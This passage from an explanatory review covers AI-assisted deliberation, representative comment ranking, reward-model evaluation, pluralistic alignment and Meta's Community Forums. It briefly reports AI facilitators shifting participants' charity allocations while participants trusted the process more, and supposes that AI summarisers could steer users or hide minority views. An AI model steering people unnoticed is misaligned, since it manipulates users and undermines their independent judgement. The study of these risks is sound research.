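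The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. Their most common reason was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also changed the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, and five minutes of chat is not much like private reflection. The finding still raises a concern about AI Reflectors, because Parisi and colleagues found that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the outcome. If this also holds for AI Reflectors, asking users whether a summary seems fair would not reveal whether the AI had steered them.

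Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied how language models deliberate among themselves, using 1,980 discussions between five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The study measures whether participants who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair, it calculates the correlation between their ratings of various considerations and the correlation between their rankings of policies. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations. If every pair had a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, the score would be 0.8. A group whose members disagree strongly can still score well if their disagreement about policy reflects their disagreement about reasons.

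The AI groups deliberated as respectfully and argued as well as human ones, but their scores rose only slightly, mostly on the less ethically contested topics. The AI groups began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Their views moved further apart during deliberation, whereas human views usually move closer together. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning but should not deliberate on their own.

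*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a different distortion, in which simulated groups ended in agreement more often than the human groups they imitated. Both studies are evidence against replacing citizens with simulations. They count less against AI Reflectors, which get their opinions from people. But the second step of an AI Reflector has a model combine conflicting views by itself, and a model that overstated agreement would hide minority views.

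Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine rests on a misreading of Habermas, who does not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Revel and Pénigaud also call the machine's name controversial, because Habermas thinks people must give reasons to one another, and adding up their statements doesn't replace that. An AI Reflector partly avoids the objection to consensus by reporting disagreements, but its users don't talk to one another either.

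*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that tools like the Habermas Machine save work for the mediator but still require participants to read, write and come back. Revel and Pénigaud see that effort as the main benefit, because people form their preferences by reflecting on them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* suggests testing whether participants are more capable after the process than before it, which would help decide between the two approaches.

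### Making room for minorities in comment sections

Most public discussion has no organiser, for instance under news articles. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) study which comments a website should show first. Websites often choose the most popular or most civil ones, which can shut out legitimate views. The team, mostly at Meta, adds a requirement of justified representation to whatever score the website already uses.

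Suppose an article has 100 readers and room for five comments. Sixty readers approve the same five comments, 20 others approve only a sixth comment, and the rest approve none. Ranking by approval displays the majority's five comments and none that the 20 approve.

With n readers and k slots, justified representation requires that in every group of at least n/k readers who all approve the same comment, at least one member approves a displayed comment. Here n/k is 100/5 = 20, so the smaller group qualifies, and the website must replace one of the majority's comments with the sixth. The same rule prevents the failure of bridging described above. With 200 people and five slots, any 40 who share a preference qualify, so the website could not ignore both parties in favour of two unusual people.

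The guarantee is weak, though, because the whole group would count as represented if just one of the 20 also approved one of the majority's comments. The other 19 would be too few to qualify on their own, so the website could go back to the original five.

Revel and colleagues define the price of justified representation as the best total score without the requirement divided by the best total score with it. In the example, total approvals fall from 5 × 60 = 300 to 4 × 60 + 20 = 260, so the price is about 1.15. For a bridging score, the price can be as high as k, the number of slots, so a website with ten slots might keep only a tenth of its score. If the website scores comments by their text alone, the price has no upper limit.

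The price is much lower when opinion divides into a few camps. If everyone belongs to one of g camps, and each camp has a comment that all its members approve, g slots are enough to represent everyone. The website can fill the other k − g slots with its highest-scoring comments, so the price is at most k/(k − g). For two camps and eight slots, that is 8/6, or about 1.33.

To test this on real opinions, the team used comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments using three scores. The first was the number of approvals, as a stand-in for engagement. The second was the lowest of the approval rates among left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants. The third came from Perspective API, a set of Google text classifiers, and was higher for comments with qualities such as curiosity and respect.

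Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so the team used an approximate algorithm called GreedyCC. It adds comments one at a time to reach participants who are still unrepresented. Once every qualifying group is represented, it fills the remaining slots with the highest-scoring comments.

| Score | Questions already satisfying justified representation | Participants who approved none of the eight comments, before and after | Average price |
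|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval across political groups | 5 of 10 | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 4% → 2% | 1.18 |

A price of 1.05 means giving up about 5% of total approvals. The price was this low because GreedyCC never needed more than two of the eight slots to represent every qualifying group. The higher price for Perspective API, 1.18, is misleading because its selections already met the requirement. It reflects the approvals lost by using GreedyCC when no change was necessary, and a website could avoid that loss by checking its original selection first.

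The algorithm needs data on which comments each person approves of, but not on anyone's politics or race, and the groups it protects can change from one article to the next. Most of the approvals in this test were Remesh's predictions, which the researchers converted into yes or no. They also reranked old comments without showing the new selection to anyone, so the 5% loss is in predicted approvals, not clicks or visits. Revel and colleagues call for live experiments before any website adopts the method.

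Justified representation also doesn't depend on the order of the displayed comments, although readers may never reach the eighth comment. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) discusses rankings that are proportional from the top down. If a tenth of participants agree on enough ideas, they should get about one of the first ten places and two of the first twenty.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which Revel co-wrote, applies a similar division of labour to fact-checking. The team proposes that both people and language models write Community Notes, but that only people rate them. Developers could then train the models on predicted ratings from users with different viewpoints, rewarding notes likely to score high for helpfulness. The team warns that this might produce notes that are bland, or persuasive but false,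 and that human raters might not keep up with the volume. The paper reports no trial of the proposal.

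## How can people who disagree have a say in how AI behaves?

Developers use people's judgements to train most chatbots. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

A common version of this method assumes that an annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability

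1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A. The scores fit best when r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A language model trained only to maximise the score would then give A to everyone, including the 30% who prefer B.

### How well do reward models learn preferences?

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined what a reward model learns from such choices. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers, meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless, and two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. OpenAssistant had trained the earlier model on tasks such as summarising, and the later one on those tasks plus Anthropic's dataset. Both models are old and small, with 435 million parameters each, so the results may not hold for current systems.

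Feature imprint, one of three measures the study introduced, is how much a particular quality adds to an answer's score. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features: helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 others that a reward model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence. A regression then estimated each feature's effect, holding the prompt and the other features constant. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

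Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model fails to score the annotator's choice above the rejected answer. It was 43% for the earlier model and 26% for the later one. The 26% is a share of all pairs, although the abstract links it to the pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators. Both models failed on 18% of all pairs, and only the later one failed on another 8%.

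Many pairs may have had no better answer, so the 26% is not simply an error rate. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell the answers apart either. Where GPT-4 Turbo did prefer one answer, it agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The annotators of the pairs that both models got wrong may have been careless or held a minority view. It's impossible to tell which from the dataset, because only one person judged each prompt.

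Alignment robustness is how well the reward model's agreement with annotators holds up under small changes of style. Another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning, and agreement fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of losing agreement were 13% higher when the chosen answer became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but they suggest that a more positive tone can by itself slightly raise an answer's score.

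### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Asking more people about each prompt doesn't help if the answers they can choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If a model only writes secular replies, annotators can't show which kind they prefer. Revel is one of the paper's 15 authors, most of whom worked at Meta.

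The team first measured how much preferences vary. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three to express two opposite values and a balance between them.

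Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions along which values differ around the world, according to the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions.

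The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, so the models' answers did not match the preferences of the other 59%. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

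Chance may partly explain why people's scores vary more than models' scores. A typical person's scores are based on about 14 relevant prompts and a model's on about 42, so people's scores would be more spread out even if their underlying preferences were equally varied. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

Developers usually produce the answers for annotators by sampling a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words, but differently worded answers can still express the same values. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent samples have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Zhang and colleagues found that this chance averaged about 15% across models for traditional values and 30% for survival values. More randomness did not reliably produce more variety in values.

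They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, though the instruction mentioned neither.

To test whether this helps training, the team took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and collected independent samples from one model, independent samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o picked the answers that best fitted a given value, and the team fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then judged whether the fine-tuned models expressed that value better than the originals. Models fine-tuned on independent samples won about half the time, no better than chance,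 even when the samples came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated samples won roughly 70 to 90% of the time.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a value only if the answers differ on it. But GPT-4o stood in for people in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that users with traditional values would prefer the resulting model. A model's range of "diverse values" may also omit views that rarely appear in its training data.

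The team used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full dataset is not representative of the five countries.

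Human comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly let language models make them instead. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often chose a neutral option when they answered directly and one was available. They chose a tie far less often when they compared arguments for the two sides, and holding a debate first usually didn't restore their neutrality.

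A model may pick an argument because it is better written, without favouring its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues found signs of this in the transcripts. But training a chatbot on those verdicts could still push it towards one side of a divisive question.

### Recording disagreement is not the same as settling it

Suppose a dataset shows that 60% of people want a secular reply to the grieving user and 40% want a religious one. That still doesn't tell a developer what the chatbot should write. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values differ. They distinguish three aims:

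- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of views that people hold, so the reply might offer both kinds of comfort.
- **Steerable pluralism** follows a stated perspective, so a user who mentions their faith gets a religious reply.
- **Distributional pluralism** reproduces the proportions in a population, so six in ten replies are secular.

If the chatbot picked replies at random in the 60:40 proportion, 48% of users would get the kind they didn't want, compared with 40% if everyone got a secular reply. Matching proportions makes more sense for predicting survey results than for consoling someone.

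Developers must also decide whose preferences to match. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people may disagree throughout the development of an AI system, including about whether to build it at all, what data to collect, how to label the data and what the system should optimise. Someone has to combine these preferences into a decision, and at present this mostly happens implicitly or not at all. They propose using social choice theory to select and evaluate an explicit rule for each stage, but do not test any particular mechanism.

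Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts by giving different users different replies. It can't settle whether a company should release a dangerous new model, because everyone has to live with the same decision.

### How much power should the public have?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which Revel co-wrote with 13 others, proposes a framework called Democracy Levels for describing who makes decisions about how AI behaves. The framework measures how much power an organisation, such as an AI company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process, meaning one that treats participants as equals at an essential stage.

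| Level | What the democratic process does | What the organisation must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | Consult the public, on questions and at times of its own choosing |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect by default | Set out in advance how it may amend or veto them |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | Give up its veto, unless a decision is infeasible |
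| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | Commit to the conditions in advance, such as the planned release of a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Hand over control of the process itself, with checks and balances |

Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a language model, then edited the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues place this at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for editing and rejecting the principles, and level 3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt them. Revel and Pénigaud's case against binding AI summaries doesn't apply to such a commitment, because people would make the binding decisions.

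A higher level is not always better, because an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision. The framework therefore also includes criteria for the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the results, and public trust. For instance, participants should be representative and well informed, and outsiders should be able to check whether the organisation keeps its commitments. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts are at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to be representative.

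Ovadya and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Users should decide for themselves.** The authors agree for most decisions, but not for those that affect other people. Switching between AI systems can also be difficult.
- **Governments should regulate instead.** They consider regulation essential but often slow, and point out that AI companies operate across borders and that some governments are themselves undemocratic.
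- **Companies should serve their shareholders.** They reply that profit benefits society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, and that public trust may become valuable to shareholders too.
- **Democracy would slow AI down.** They accept that it can be slow, but think better methods could make it faster.
- **Ordinary people lack expertise.** They would leave technical questions to experts, but many decisions about AI depend on values, and citizens' assemblies have handled comparably complex subjects with expert help.

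The reply about shareholders seems the least convincing. Public trust gives a company a reason to consult people, and perhaps to adopt decisions that cost it little, but much less reason to honour one that would cost it billions. Levels 3 and above therefore probably depend on legal commitments that executives can't easily undo.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted the public about AI through Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Revel joined Meta's research laboratory in September 2024, almost a year after the first forum on generative AI.

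That forum was a deliberative poll held in four countries in October 2023, with 1,545 participants. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots in small online groups managed by software, and questioned experts. A control group of 1,108 people took the before-and-after surveys without deliberating.

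| Country | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group. In Spain and the United States, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by over 11 points, so participants did not simply become less critical. The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also became more similar.

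Broxmeyer reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that opinion on some questions shifted by as much as 20.5%. Support grew for letting chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, and a majority backed this as long as users know about it. After deliberating, a majority also accepted human-like chatbots on the same condition.

Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and generalise the results to each country's population. This may be too confident, because only about 9% of the people YouGov first interviewed took part. Weighting the results by age, gender and education can't fully correct for a greater interest in AI among those who spent a weekend discussing it.

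Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, reports that the forum's results guided features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity, informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. An outsider can't tell from this whether Meta would have made the same choices anyway. Chatbots that remember their users are also plausibly good for business, so the forum did little to test whether Meta would accept an unwelcome answer.

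Ovadya and colleagues put the forums at level 1 because they only inform Meta's decisions. Hélène Landemore, who defends sortition, was harsher in an interview with Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum, calling Meta "completely intransparent about the outcomes" and saying the exercise sounded increasingly like "a big PR push". Landemore was relatively close to the people who run the forums but did not know what would happen to the recommendations. Landemore thinks the profit motive makes companies unreliable hosts for public deliberation and that it should be publicly funded.

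Landemore also pointed out that Meta had cut the number of participants from about 6,000 in an earlier forum on the metaverse to 1,500, and had spent a third as much money. But the smaller total is weak evidence of declining commitment, because the earlier forum covered 32 countries, with an average of just under 200 people in each, while the 2023 forum had nearly 400 per country.

Meta held its next forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The 887 participants, from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what happens. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they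 also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

In the same announcement, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, hold calls to update past participants, and support independent researchers studying the data. Meta's account of the 2023 forum partly answers Landemore's complaint about secrecy. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, also updated in March 2026, names no specific product change that came from the 2024 forum.

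In November 2025, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for high-risk medical or financial tasks. They were more willing to let agents act independently if users had safeguards such as the right to give final approval. For future forums to reach level 2, the companies would have to ask participants for rules that companies could apply directly, and say beforehand why they might reject a rule.
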